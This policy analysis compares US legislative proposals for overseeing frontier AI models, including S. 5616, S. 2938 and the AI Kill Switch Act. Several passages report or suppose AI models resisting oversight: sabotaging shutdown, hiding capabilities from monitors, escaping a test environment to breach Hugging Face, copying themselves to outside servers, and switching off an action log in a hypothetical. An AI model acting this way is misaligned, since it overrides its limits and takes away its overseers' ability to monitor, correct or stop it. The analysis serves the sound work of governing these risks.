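The Center for AI Policy says its draft *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024) corresponds to the fourth "line of effort" in an action plan by the consultancy Gladstone AI, which had approached more than 45 government offices, nonprofits and AI laboratories. The 284-page plan recommends what the government should do across several areas, and the Center wrote statutory language for one of them. The Center did not endorse every suggestion in the plan.

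The Act had no sponsor in Congress when Chilson criticized it in 2024. The following April, the Center released a new version, the Responsible AI Act of 2025, which kept the dedicated federal office, security rules for data centers, legal liability for developers and emergency powers. But it would cover far fewer companies, exempting makers of narrow AI tools and developers who spend less than $1 billion on training, according to the announcement by the Center for AI Policy (2025). The $1 billion threshold is ten times the $100 million threshold in the AI Kill Switch Act.

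The Center's 2025 draft also changed who checks frontier systems. Independent private auditors would examine each system and certify that its safeguards were good enough to prevent a catastrophe. The new office, now called the Frontier AI Administration, would review the audit and could demand more safeguards before issuing a deployment permit. The government would not have to build all the technical expertise itself, but licensing would depend on auditors who might be lenient if the developers chose and paid them.

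The announcement describes permits for deployment but not for training. If the Center dropped the training permit, it gave up the part of the 2024 Act that would have forced Halden to pause mid-run. The redraft also addressed one complaint about the emergency powers by providing compensation for innocent parties.

In *Model Legislation* (2025), the Center for AI Policy described its new draft as "something like the minimum set of policies" needed to protect humanity, but admitted that it was ambitious by the standards of Congress in mid-2025. The Center invited congressional offices to borrow parts of the draft, with or without credit.

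### Who still supports licensing

Altman had changed his emphasis by the time he returned to the Senate in May 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the hearing was "worlds away" from his first appearance. In 2023 he had urged Congress to license and audit powerful models, but now he praised American innovation and told senators to "keep doing the things that have worked for so long."

In June 2026, OpenAI proposed a federal system whose evaluators could not block a release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). Eight days later, Anthropic published a plan, modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration's testing of aircraft, that would let the government block or reverse a deployment. Of the companies' proposals, Anthropic's comes closest to what Altman described in 2023, though its main check would come after a model is trained.

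Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that favors strict federal standards, also proposes an alternative to licensing before training. Under ARI's *Frontier AI Framework* (2026), the government would examine each covered developer, including its safety practices, "from the outset," but officials would normally have to go to court to halt a model's development or use. ARI would reserve emergency action for an imminent threat that existing standards do not cover.

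Some legal researchers still take licensing's basic premise seriously. *Governing AI R&D* (2025) starts from the position that restricting the release of dangerous models is in the public interest, and it concludes that effective regulation is possible if Congress drafts it with the likely constitutional challenges in mind. But the campaign for permits before training has lost its best-known industry supporter, and the Center's later draft emphasizes deployment.

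The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the United States now has a licensing system without a statute. When OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, Altman called the restriction "bad news." On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. OpenAI had needed something close to the government permission that Altman recommended in 2023. But he had proposed an agency that would hold developers to safety standards, whereas in the summer of 2026 OpenAI had no published standard to meet and no formal decision to appeal.

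## The case for federal review before release

Some senators would let companies train any model but have federal officials examine the finished model before release. Under the stronger proposals, officials could forbid the release. Senators introduced bills along these lines in December 2024 and September 2025, and Senate leaders spent much of 2026 negotiating another.

Review before release gives officials a model to test, which is its main advantage over licensing before training. They can ask it for help with a weapon and judge the answers, whereas a licensing panel would have only the developer's forecast. A halt also does less damage before release than after, because no hospital or software company depends on the model yet. If the model is open-weight, a halt can work only before release.

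Supporters also want government experts to do some of the testing. Senator Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, said that "meaningful legislation" would send the most powerful models to the national laboratories, as Rozen reported in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (2026). Some of those laboratories design nuclear weapons, so their scientists may recognize a dangerous answer that a company's staff would miss.

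But a review at release does not address theft of the weights or internal use before release, the risks that worry supporters of licensing. In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and other advocacy groups asked for more examination of models before companies deploy them, "both internally and externally." The 2024 and 2025 bills define deployment as giving access to someone outside the developer's custody, so neither would delay internal use.

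### The Preserving American Dominance in AI Act

In April 2024, Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King sent the leaders of the Senate's AI working group a framework for federal oversight of the hardware, development and deployment of frontier models, according to *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from the Office of Senator Jack Reed. In the letter, which Reed's office also published, the senators described the reporting rules in President Biden's executive order and urged Congress to consider "a permanent framework." Trump revoked the order nine months later, which supported their case for permanence.

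AGORA's *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) notes that the four senators proposed several bodies that could do the work, without choosing one. On December 19, 2024, they and Senator Maggie Hassan introduced a bill that would give it to the Commerce Department. The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), or S. 5616, would create an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office there, run by a Senate-confirmed Under Secretary with national security experience. Eight agencies, including the Energy Department and the National Security Agency, would each lend the office at least one employee for a year or more. The office could also hire up to 50 people outside the usual civil service rules, and the bill authorizes $50 million for its work.

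The office would deal with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber threats, and could not require developers to test for anything else. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, had already asked for a wider scope. Its *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) praised the framework but argued that it should also address the difficulty of controlling autonomous systems, which could cause a catastrophe even when their users mean well.

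The senators kept the narrower scope. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Senator Maggie Hassan's office, emphasized the misuse of models by foreign adversaries. ARI's *Senators intro bipartisan AI bill to mitigate existential risks* called the bill the first comprehensive legislation on "the existential risks posed by AI," which is odd because the bill's review office could not require any test for loss of control.

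### How the office would judge a model

Before deploying a frontier model, a developer would have to run an evaluation designed by the office and submit the results with a notice that it wants to deploy. The office would assess the results and could demand any further materials it needed.

The evaluation would measure whether the model raises the danger above a "baseline risk," which the bill defines as a person's ability to create one of the five threats without access to a covered frontier model. Suppose 5 of 100 volunteers can use textbooks, search engines and small AI models to work out a key step in making a virus. With the new model from Halden, the invented company, 30 of 100 can. The office would compare the two results and then assess whether Halden's safeguards address the increase.

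Halden could not lower its score by showing that 30 people also reach the answer with a rival's frontier model, because the baseline excludes all covered frontier models. Anthropic made a similar argument in June 2026, when it showed that older, weaker models could write the same exploit code as Fable 5. Under S. 5616, that comparison would affect the baseline only if the weaker models fell outside the bill's definition of a covered frontier model, for instance because they were trained with less computing power. The exclusion is sensible because otherwise each company could justify a slightly more dangerous model by pointing to the last one released. But it also means the office could block a model that adds nothing to what the public can already get.

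The Under Secretary could prohibit deployment if the review found "insufficiently mitigated" risks to national security. The office would have to explain its decision to Halden, which could then fix the model and request a second review, or appeal to the Commerce Secretary. Anyone who knowingly deployed a prohibited model could go to prison for up to 10 years. Other violations would bring fines of up to $1 million a day, and the attorney general could ask a federal court to enforce the law.

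However, the bill has a serious gap. It bars the deployment of a model that the Under Secretary has already prohibited, but no clause expressly bars deployment during a review. After submitting its notice and results, Halden could argue that it was free to publish the weights the next morning. The sponsors presumably didn't intend this. The Commerce Secretary could close the gap with a regulation setting timelines, such as requiring notice three months before release. But that leaves a lot to a regulation, because a prohibition issued after Halden has published the weights is nearly useless.

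The definition of a covered model adds to the difficulty because it includes only models "accessible to users in the United States," and a company could argue that an unreleased model isn't accessible to anyone yet. A court would probably reject that reading, since it would defeat the purpose of a review before release, but the sponsors could have prevented the argument by adding a few words to the definition.

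### Up to 190 days

The bill sets a time limit for each step:

| Step | Limit | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| First review | 90 days | 90 days |
| Notice of the result | 5 days | 95 days |
| Second review, if Halden requests one | 90 days | 185 days |
| Notice of the second result | 5 days | 190 days |

The two reviews could therefore take 190 days. That excludes the time Halden needs to run the evaluation, improve its safeguards and apply for the second review, as well as any wait before the office accepts its notice and the first 90 days begin. The Commerce Secretary would have another 90 days to decide an appeal, so a company that appealed only after a second refusal could wait 280 days.

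A fast-moving developer could finish several models in that time. If Halden released four models every seven weeks, a single review with its notice period could last almost twice that long, and Halden would produce about 15 more models in 190 days.

Under the bill, the office "may" review a model after receiving notice, so it could let minor variants through and concentrate on models with new abilities. But the bill sets no early deadline for the office to tell a developer that it won't review a model, and it doesn't define how much a company can change a model before it counts as a new one. A cautious company might run the evaluation and send a notice for every update, then wait to hear whether the office objected.

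The bill never got a hearing on these points. Romney and his colleagues introduced it about two weeks before that Congress ended, and AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) lists it as defunct. Its supporters knew the timing was poor. Brad Carson, president of ARI, called the bill "a bipartisan launchpad for action next Congress."

### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

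Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a different kind of review in the next Congress with S. 2938, introduced on September 29, 2025. The bill would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a testing program for AI systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. The program would include classified testing, attacks by expert "red teams" that try to get around a model's safeguards, and, where feasible, independent assessments by third parties. The department would look for a much wider set of dangers than S. 5616 allows, including loss of control and harm to civil liberties and the labor market.

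Section 4 requires each developer to participate in the program and to hand over materials that the Energy Secretary requests, which can include the model's code, training data and weights. Its "prohibition on deployment" applies to developers that don't do both. The bill doesn't set a passing mark for the tests or let the Secretary forbid a model's release because of its results.

Suppose Halden cooperates fully and the testers conclude that its model would greatly help someone make a virus. The department would give Halden a formal report on the risks and could recommend ways to contain them, but S. 2938 would not itself stop Halden from releasing the model. The report might still have consequences, because it would give officials much better evidence than Commerce showed in June 2026 for using some other power.

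A developer that refused to participate in the program, or deployed a model without complying, would be fined at least $1 million a day. A year of refusal would cost at least $365 million, a thousand times New York's fine for going a year without a disclosure statement. S. 5616 instead makes $1 million a day the maximum fine.

The fines also don't depend on a release. The bill's definition of a developer includes anyone who takes steps to start a training run for a covered system, so the Energy Department could probably demand the weights of a model that a company used only internally. The department would learn about some dangers earlier than the Commerce office in S. 5616, but it would have no power to act on them.

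S. 2938 puts no time limit on testing, which gives developers one reason to fear it more than S. 5616. It also does not define what counts as participating. An Energy Secretary who insisted that a company was not participating until the tests were finished could delay its release until then. The company would probably challenge that in court, but it would lose sales in the meantime.

Hawley and Blumenthal designed the program mainly to inform Congress. Within 360 days of the bill becoming law, the Energy Secretary would have to send Congress a detailed plan for permanent oversight, including recommended standards and licensing requirements, and then update it every year. The department would also develop options for handling artificial superintelligence, including nationalization, if such a system seemed likely to arise. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

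The argument for gathering evidence first is reasonable, because nobody has agreed on how much help with a virus is too much, and an official who has to choose a passing mark in the first year might choose badly. Under S. 2938, Congress would see test results from real models before deciding. But it would then have to pass a second law, and it hasn't yet passed the first. If the first plan took the full 360 days, there would be at least a year in which the government might know that a model was dangerous and have no authority under the program to block it.

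Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, appears to have adopted the program in a much larger 2026 draft, whose title has initials that spell "TRUMP AMERICA AI." Title VI of the U.S. Senate's *The Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance Advancing Machine intelligence* has sections on an "obligation to participate" and an "advanced artificial intelligence evaluation program," the same headings that Hawley and Blumenthal used. The draft also includes child safety rules, copyright provisions, a section on preemption, and the repeal of the law that shields websites from liability for their users' posts.

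Because the package contains so much, each part's chances depend on the others. Blackburn and Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, discussed the draft with Trump in the summer but did not get a final endorsement, according to IAPP's *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails*.

### The Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar talks

Cruz was also negotiating a narrower bill with Senate Majority Leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. This was the most serious attempt so far to let the government block releases, because Thune controlled the Senate's schedule and Cruz ran the committee that would handle the bill. The senators had published no text when Stan (2026) described the talks on September 14 in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Most of what is known about the terms comes from Senate aides and lobbyists who spoke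 to Reuters.

Rozen (2026) reported in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* that the bill would place a "duty of care" on developers of the most advanced models, who would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions, and courts usually apply it after someone has been hurt. According to Rozen, the senators were considering enforcing it earlier by letting the Commerce Secretary ask a developer to prove that it was taking reasonable steps and send government auditors to test its products. Reuters could not determine what would count as reasonable.

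The negotiators also wanted the government to be able to block the release of models it judged unsafe. A company could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators were still discussing how much power the government would have. If the block stayed in force during the challenge, Halden's model would stay off the market until the company won. If it took effect only after a judge approved it, the block would be close to an ordinary injunction.

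In return, developers would get preemption, meaning the bill would stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain risks, such as the use of AI to design nuclear or biological weapons. Some opponents of state regulation regard this as essential. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argued that a federal framework would benefit consumers and industry only if it replaced the patchwork of state rules. ARI and its allies instead asked for a federal minimum that states could exceed, and warned Congress not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal standards.

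None of the three state laws lets an official stop a release, so supporters of a halt power seem to gain by trading those laws for a federal power to halt models. They are more likely to lose information, because the officials who held the new power would know less about when to use it if Congress overrode the states' rules on incident reports and audits without replacing them.

The three senators were apparently almost ready to propose a bill when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold, according to a Punchbowl News report relayed by Newsquawk, a financial news service. Cruz canceled a committee session scheduled before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety legislation. But on September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce the bill as early as the following week. Pressure on Congress also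 grew when Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned around then with a warning that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

The momentum didn't last. A day later, Gold reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (2026) that senators were divided over how far the bill should go. One dispute was about who would test the models, and Cantwell wanted the national laboratories to do it. She also included cyberattacks among the dangers to test for, while Cruz mentioned only biological and nuclear threats. Trump then said on September 14 that existing law already gave the government adequate tools, which suggested he wouldn't sign a new law.

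Cruz and Klobuchar confirmed on September 29 that the talks had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session, between the November election and the start of the new Congress in January, and that he was "frustrated by that."

Cantwell published her own framework on October 7. It has six principles and covers catastrophic risks and other AI harms, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) emphasized government testing. Her views may soon matter more than those of the Republicans in the talks, because Democrats take control of the Senate in January and she, as the Commerce Committee's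 top Democrat, is the natural choice to lead the committee. The Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), published on December 4, suggests that the party has remained interested in the issue since the election.

### The cost of waiting

One objection to all of these proposals is that most models are useful, and a review delays the useful ones along with the dangerous ones. These delays can harm the public as well as reduce sales. A model that finds software vulnerabilities helps the people who fix them as well as the people who exploit them, so delaying its release can leave hospitals and banks exposed for longer.

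S. 5616 counts any access outside the developer's custody as deployment. A company that wanted to give a powerful model only to trusted security teams, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, would first have to complete the evaluation and notify the government. If the Under Secretary then prohibited deployment, the security teams would lose access to the model too.

The sponsors of S. 5616 anticipated part of the objection in the bill's opening section, which states that the government should address extreme risks while making sure that American companies can keep an advantage over foreign adversaries, and that new requirements should not shut out new entrants. The bill's compute threshold helps new entrants because a small company training below 10^26 operations would have no obligations to the office. Thune responded more broadly in September, telling reporters that Congress could put guardrails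 around the most serious threats "without in any way harming" America's position in the AI race, according to Rozen.

Thune's claim is too strong, because a binding review will sometimes hold back a harmless model, and foreign competitors will use the time. A better defense is that a short delay does little harm compared with a mistake that nobody can undo, such as publishing the weights of a model that can guide someone through making a virus. That defense works for a delay of a few weeks, but it is much weaker for the 95 days that S. 5616 allows for a first review, during which a developer may release several models. Even the voluntary 30-day review suggested in Trump's June 2026 order met "notable internal pushback," according to Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal*.

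Antitrust law offers a possible compromise. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and usually wait 30 days before completing the deal. Officials can extend the wait by asking for more information, but if they do nothing, the companies may go ahead. Under a similar rule, Halden could not publish its weights while officials were reading its test results, and a company with an unremarkable model would wait about a month.

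## The case for emergency shutdown orders after an incident

Even a one-month wait would apply to every frontier model, including harmless ones. Some members of Congress would instead let companies train and release models freely, and have the government step in only when a model goes wrong. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, take this approach in their AI Kill Switch Act. "We don't slow down how they build their models," Lieu told CNBC on August 6, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026).

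The bill is closer to a product recall than to crash testing, the comparison Lieu made. A recall begins after a car is sold, when somebody finds a defect, whereas carmakers have to meet crash standards before the sale.

The main appeal of acting after an incident is that officials know at least roughly what the model did, whereas pre-release tests may not predict how it behaves in the world. This approach also doesn't delay developers whose models behave well.

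### Where the bill came from

Lieu and Moran introduced the bill on July 23, 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. Press reports, including Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), linked the two events.

The dates make it unlikely that the incident produced the bill. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) placed both the breakout and Hugging Face's announcement in the week before July 23, which began on Monday, July 13. The draft on Lieu's website is stamped 1:07 p.m. that Monday, so Lieu had a complete 15-page text by the first afternoon of that week. The draft also excludes anything a model does during structured testing, which would be odd for a bill written in response to a test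 that went wrong.

The June export controls on Anthropic's models are more likely than the hack to have influenced the bill. Rep. Ted Lieu had questioned the controls' legal basis in a June 18 letter to the Commerce Department, and his office cited them along with the OpenAI incident when announcing the bill. The hack probably did more to draw attention to the bill than to shape its text.

### Which companies and models it covers

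The bill applies to AI systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing at market prices. A company has duties under the bill if it operates such a system or a product containing one, offers the system to others through a hosted or similar service, and earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

The requirement can also apply to a company that didn't develop the model. If another firm built a popular assistant on the model from Halden, a hypothetical company, and earned enough from it, that firm would have to be able to shut the assistant down.

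The revenue condition is badly worded. If "such technology" means one particular model, the bill wouldn't cover a model released this year until January at the earliest, because that model earned nothing last year. By then its developer may have replaced it. A court would probably count revenue from all of a company's large models together, but the sponsors could have made that explicit.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, would have 90 days to update the definitions of covered companies and models, and would revise them every year. CISA could use these updates to extend the law to more companies and models. The list of incidents would stay as Congress wrote it, contrary to Roll Call's report that CISA would also decide which incidents count.

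Lieu told CNBC that the bill as written doesn't affect open-weight models, though they might become "part of the alert system" later. He called them a difficult problem because people who download a model can change it however they want. CISA would have to consider how companies make their weights available when it updates the definitions, so it might try to cover open-weight developers without a new law.

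### The ability to shut down

CISA would also have 90 days to issue the rule requiring covered companies to keep a working off switch. Companies would also need to be able to suspend a single account or "use pattern" that they or the Homeland Security Secretary identified as risking an incident, breaking the law or violating the company's terms of service.

The text describes graduated measures for responding to credible evidence that an incident may happen. If Halden's model began probing its customers' networks without being instructed to, Halden could slow the model down, limit its computing power or disable its access to outside networks. If those measures failed, Halden could suspend the model or move customers to an earlier version, and shut the model down only as a last resort.

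CISA would only have to consider requiring a graduated response framework, although Lieu's office announced that the bill would "establish" one. It would also have to consider the risk that such measures could disrupt critical infrastructure. The bill would separately require CISA to publish voluntary standards for shutting models down, with a deadline of 180 days, three months after the deadline for the mandatory rule.

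Anthropic took two models offline within hours in June, so at least one leading developer can already shut down a hosted model. Brendan Steinhauser, CEO of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that backs the bill, pointed out that no law guarantees this. Shutdown may also be harder when other firms run the model on their own servers, or when the model resists. According to the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), researchers have documented frontier models sabotaging shutdown instructions in controlled tests, and reliable shutdown remains an open problem. CISA can require companies to have an off switch, but no one can yet guarantee that it would work on a capable model trying to defeat it.

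### The four kinds of incident

Companies would have 15 days to report a covered incident after becoming aware of it. The bill, as drafted for the U.S. House of Representatives, lists four kinds:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut a model down
- unintended behavior by a model that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- a model hiding a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
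- a loss-of-control scenario, in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

The examples of loss of control include a model disobeying instructions in a high-stakes setting, changing its own safety restrictions, subverting a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and getting unauthorized access to its own weights. The first kind of incident does not have to involve the model, since an employee who blocked a lawful shutdown instruction would apparently meet the definition.

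Under the bill's text, the Secretary must determine that a covered incident "has occurred," so a dangerous model alone is not enough. Accounts of the bill have often described this trigger imprecisely. Politico wrote that the government could act against models it "deems too dangerous," and Brad Carson, president of ARI, said it could act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm."

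In another respect, the trigger is broader than reported. Rozen (2026), in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, described loss of control as a model taking a "risky action" that its developer did not intend. The bill's definition requires an unintended goal but not a risky action. Read literally, it could cover many small failures, though it's less clear how well it fits the serious incidents of 2026.

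### An order, day by day

Suppose a shipping company uses Halden's model to manage servers. On a Monday, the company's engineers discover that the model has switched off the program that records its actions, apparently to finish a job faster. Nobody has been harmed, but the model has subverted a monitoring mechanism outside a test. Halden reports the incident on Wednesday, well before its deadline.

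CISA's staff conclude that this is a covered incident. The Homeland Security Secretary must consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence but doesn't need either to agree. The bill sets no standard of proof and gives Halden no right to respond first. At 5 p.m. on Friday, the Secretary orders Halden to shut down the model.

The order binds Halden immediately. As soon as practicable, Halden must preserve the weights and the telemetry (the technical records of what the model did), tell users how the order affects them, and confirm to the Secretary that it has complied. CISA must then verify compliance, for example by inspecting Halden's offices or records.

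Halden has until 5 p.m. on Sunday to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the model has to stay off in the meantime. If Halden files at the deadline, the Secretary has until 5 p.m. the next Friday to answer, and no answer counts as a refusal. Halden could therefore lose a week of business without the government explaining why it rejected the company's arguments.

Halden can also ask the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, to review the order, if it files within 60 days of the order. The bill doesn't require Halden to wait for the Secretary's answer, so its lawyers could file during the first weekend. But the judges have no deadline, and an ordinary appeal can take many months. Halden could ask them to suspend the order during the case, but it would normally have to show that it was likely to win and that the shutdown would do it irreparable harm.

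Halden's best argument would be that the Secretary went too far. The bill requires an order to be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. The Secretary could have ordered Halden to stop the model from managing servers until the company fixed the problem. Shutting down the whole service because a model turned off one customer's log looks excessive.

The same clause also says an order "may include" any of the actions that companies must be able to take, but the bill doesn't limit orders to those actions. If the incident revealed a flaw that Halden was about to reproduce in a larger model, a Secretary might call a pause in training proportionate and order one. That would contradict Lieu's promise not to slow development, and a court might well reject it, but the text doesn't expressly rule it out.

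The bill's most serious gap is that it sets no time limit on an order and no conditions for lifting one. If Halden fixed the flaw three weeks later, the 48-hour window for reconsideration would have closed, and the bill gives Halden no other way to ask the department to lift the order. The Secretary could presumably withdraw the order, as Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick did with the export controls in June, but would have no duty to do so. Even the Center for AI Policy's much broader 2024 draft limited a presidential emergency to a year unless Congress extended it.

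### Evidence and the report to Congress

Investigators need the weights because they may have to rerun the same model to find out why it misbehaved. If a company deleted or retrained the model, investigators would have only the records of what it did. Lieu's office said the bill would preserve evidence "so we actually learn from failures."

However, the duty to preserve evidence begins only when the order is issued. Halden's engineers could have retrained the model between Monday and Friday, out of panic or a wish to fix it, without violating the bill. The bill also adds no security requirements for the weights that companies must keep, even though thieves might want them more once the government has declared the model dangerous.

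The Secretary would have to report to Congress on the incident, the finding behind the order, the actions ordered and the company involved, but the bill sets no deadline. Nonpublic information that companies submit would be exempt from federal and state open-records laws. The public would probably hear about an order, since Halden has to notify its users, but might learn little about the reasons for it.

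### Fines of up to $20 million a day

A company that ignored an emergency order could owe up to $20 million a day in fines. For other violations, such as failing to report an incident, the maximum is $2 million a day. Before imposing a fine, the department must give the company notice and an opportunity for a hearing. The hearing protects Halden from an unfair fine but does not delay the shutdown.

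In setting a fine, the Secretary would have to weigh the gravity of the violation, the company's past conduct, its good-faith efforts to comply and whether it came forward voluntarily. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, 25 days of maximum fines would equal a full year's revenue. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about $55 million a day, so it could afford to defy an order for a while if the model were valuable enough.

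The bill contains no criminal penalties, unlike the 2024 proposals from the Center for AI Policy and Mitt Romney's group of senators. But the Secretary can ask the attorney general to sue a company that is violating the law or is about to. A judge could then order a shutdown, and executives who defied the order could be held in contempt of court.

The bill excuses a minor violation, or a "technical defect" that results in a violation, if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. The sponsors probably had paperwork errors in mind. But if Halden received an order, tried to shut the model down and found a bug in its shutdown system, it could argue that the bug is a technical defect and that it has 30 days to repair it. The bill is meant to prevent shutdown failures, so the sponsors should exclude them from the grace period.

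### The supporters' arguments

Supporters of the bill disagree about how worried people should be. Mark Beall, president of the advocacy group AI Policy Network, said that "brakes are the reason cars go fast." He argued that developers that can monitor and stop their models will release them sooner, win customers their competitors can't, and can offer those models for riskier work. Moran likewise said that AI will keep advancing, "and it should."

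Connor Leahy, the US director of ControlAI, another advocacy group, supports the same bill as a first step against the risk of human extinction from superintelligent AI. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce the risks of advanced AI, emphasized national security. He said models in controlled tests had tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves onto outside servers to avoid shutdown.

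Beall's argument explains why a developer might want an off switch, but it doesn't show why Congress has to require one. If customers reward safety, companies will build the switch anyway. A law makes more sense if one careless company can damage trust in the others, or if most of the harm would fall on people who aren't its customers. The argument also doesn't support government control of the switch, which might make some customers more nervous about relying on the model.

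Chaudhry's evidence supports the bill more directly. If models sometimes resist shutdown even in tests, companies should have to prepare for such resistance before it happens in public use. With a clear statute, the government would also not have to improvise with export law again, as it did in June.

### What the 86% poll asked

Lieu's office also cited a poll in which 86% of voters supported "this exact kind of guaranteed shutdown capability." The AI Policy Institute conducted the poll itself, surveying 1,007 likely voters through opt-in online panels on June 10 and 11, 2026. The institute asked respondents whether they agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed "off switch." Only 6% disagreed, and the rest were unsure. Support was 88% among Democrats and 83% among Republicans. The poll's margin of error was 4.2 percentage points.

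The question did not mention the government, so a respondent who wanted the developer to control the switch could also have answered yes. The AI Policy Institute acknowledges that the question didn't specify a mechanism. Voters also heard no argument against the idea, although most of the survey's other policy questions paired each option with its strongest objection. Almost anyone would agree that a powerful machine should have an off switch, and people tend to agree when asked agree-or-disagree questions.

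The poll also ended the day before the Commerce Department's order led Anthropic to shut off Fable 5 for everyone, so respondents had not seen what a government-ordered shutdown was like.

Time described the institute in 2024 as a nonprofit that advocates a more cautious approach to AI, so it isn't neutral. The poll and one of the groups backing the bill also appear to be closely connected, because Beall called the results of an earlier survey in election battlegrounds "our polling" in the AI Policy Institute's *New Polling*.

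A different question in the June survey is better evidence of how voters view government power. When voters had to choose, 65% preferred required government review of the most capable models and 22% preferred voluntary review. That is still a large majority, but it is 21 points below the figure Lieu's office used, and the question was about review, not emergency orders. The survey shows that voters like the idea of an off switch, but not that 86% want the Homeland Security Secretary to be able to use it.

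### The SAFE AI Act

A second group of House members wants to include an emergency power in a much broader law. On November 19, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy released an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. The bill would require frontier developers to have safety frameworks, report incidents and disclose more about their work. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs said it would also give the government "targeted emergency authority" to halt any model that poses "a serious and immediate danger."

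Lieu's Kill Switch Act would require the Homeland Security Secretary to show that an incident had already happened, whereas Jacobs's wording for the SAFE AI Act would let officials act on a danger before any incident. If government scientists concluded that Halden's new model could guide someone through making a virus, the Kill Switch Act would give the Secretary no power over it until an incident occurred. An official with the power Jacobs described might be able to stop it the same day. But predictions are easier to dispute than events, so the SAFE AI Act would depend much more on who judges the danger and how.

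When the three sponsors announced the outline, they didn't name the official who would hold the emergency power or explain what makes a danger serious and immediate. They promised "due process" but didn't specify whether a company would get a hearing before an order, how long an order could last, or whether it could cover training and internal use. Beyer said they were still seeking advice on the text. They did say that states could adopt stronger protections.

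The sponsors released a discussion draft on December 2, according to a statement from Beyer carried by Targeted News Service. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) wrote in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the draft would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones. They described a similar structure in Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act and Senator Adam Schiff's new MONITOR Act, which would also require approval before any advanced model's release. In laws like these, an emergency order would be a backup for dangers that the ordinary checks had missed, whereas it is the main protection under the Kill Switch Act.

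### Would an order come too late?

*'We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike'* (2026), a Common Dreams article about Beyer's push for AI regulation in September, states the obvious objection to waiting for an incident in its title. An order justified by 10 deaths would come too late to save those people. If a model has copied itself onto outside servers, shutting down the developer's servers won't stop the copies.

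Anthropic CEO Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of losing control of a model depends on how carefully developers train it, how well they can see what it is doing internally, and whether they hold it back "when something looks wrong." The Kill Switch Act doesn't regulate training and can't hold back a release.

The bill's supporters can fairly reply that three of the four kinds of incident require no harm. The Secretary could act before anyone died if a model hid its actions, interfered with a shutdown instruction or pursued a goal of its own. A model that gained unauthorized access to its own weights would trigger the power before it had copied itself. The company would also have to be able to shut the model down whether or not the government issued an order, and could do so at the first sign of trouble.

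That reply depends on somebody noticing the warning signs. A model that conceals its actions well leaves little evidence, and the bill does not count signs that appear in structured tests, where researchers are most likely to be watching. The reply is also weaker when a model obeys the wrong person than when it disobeys. If a terrorist persuaded Halden's model to explain how to make a virus, the model might show no sign of resisting control, and the first visible incident could be an outbreak.

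An order issued after a disaster can still prevent another one. The Federal Aviation Administration grounded Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2019, after two crashes had killed 346 people, and so protected those who would have boarded the plane afterwards. Emergency orders make sense for AI failures of that kind, which may recur but do limited harm each time. They are a poor main defense against a failure that could kill millions the first time.

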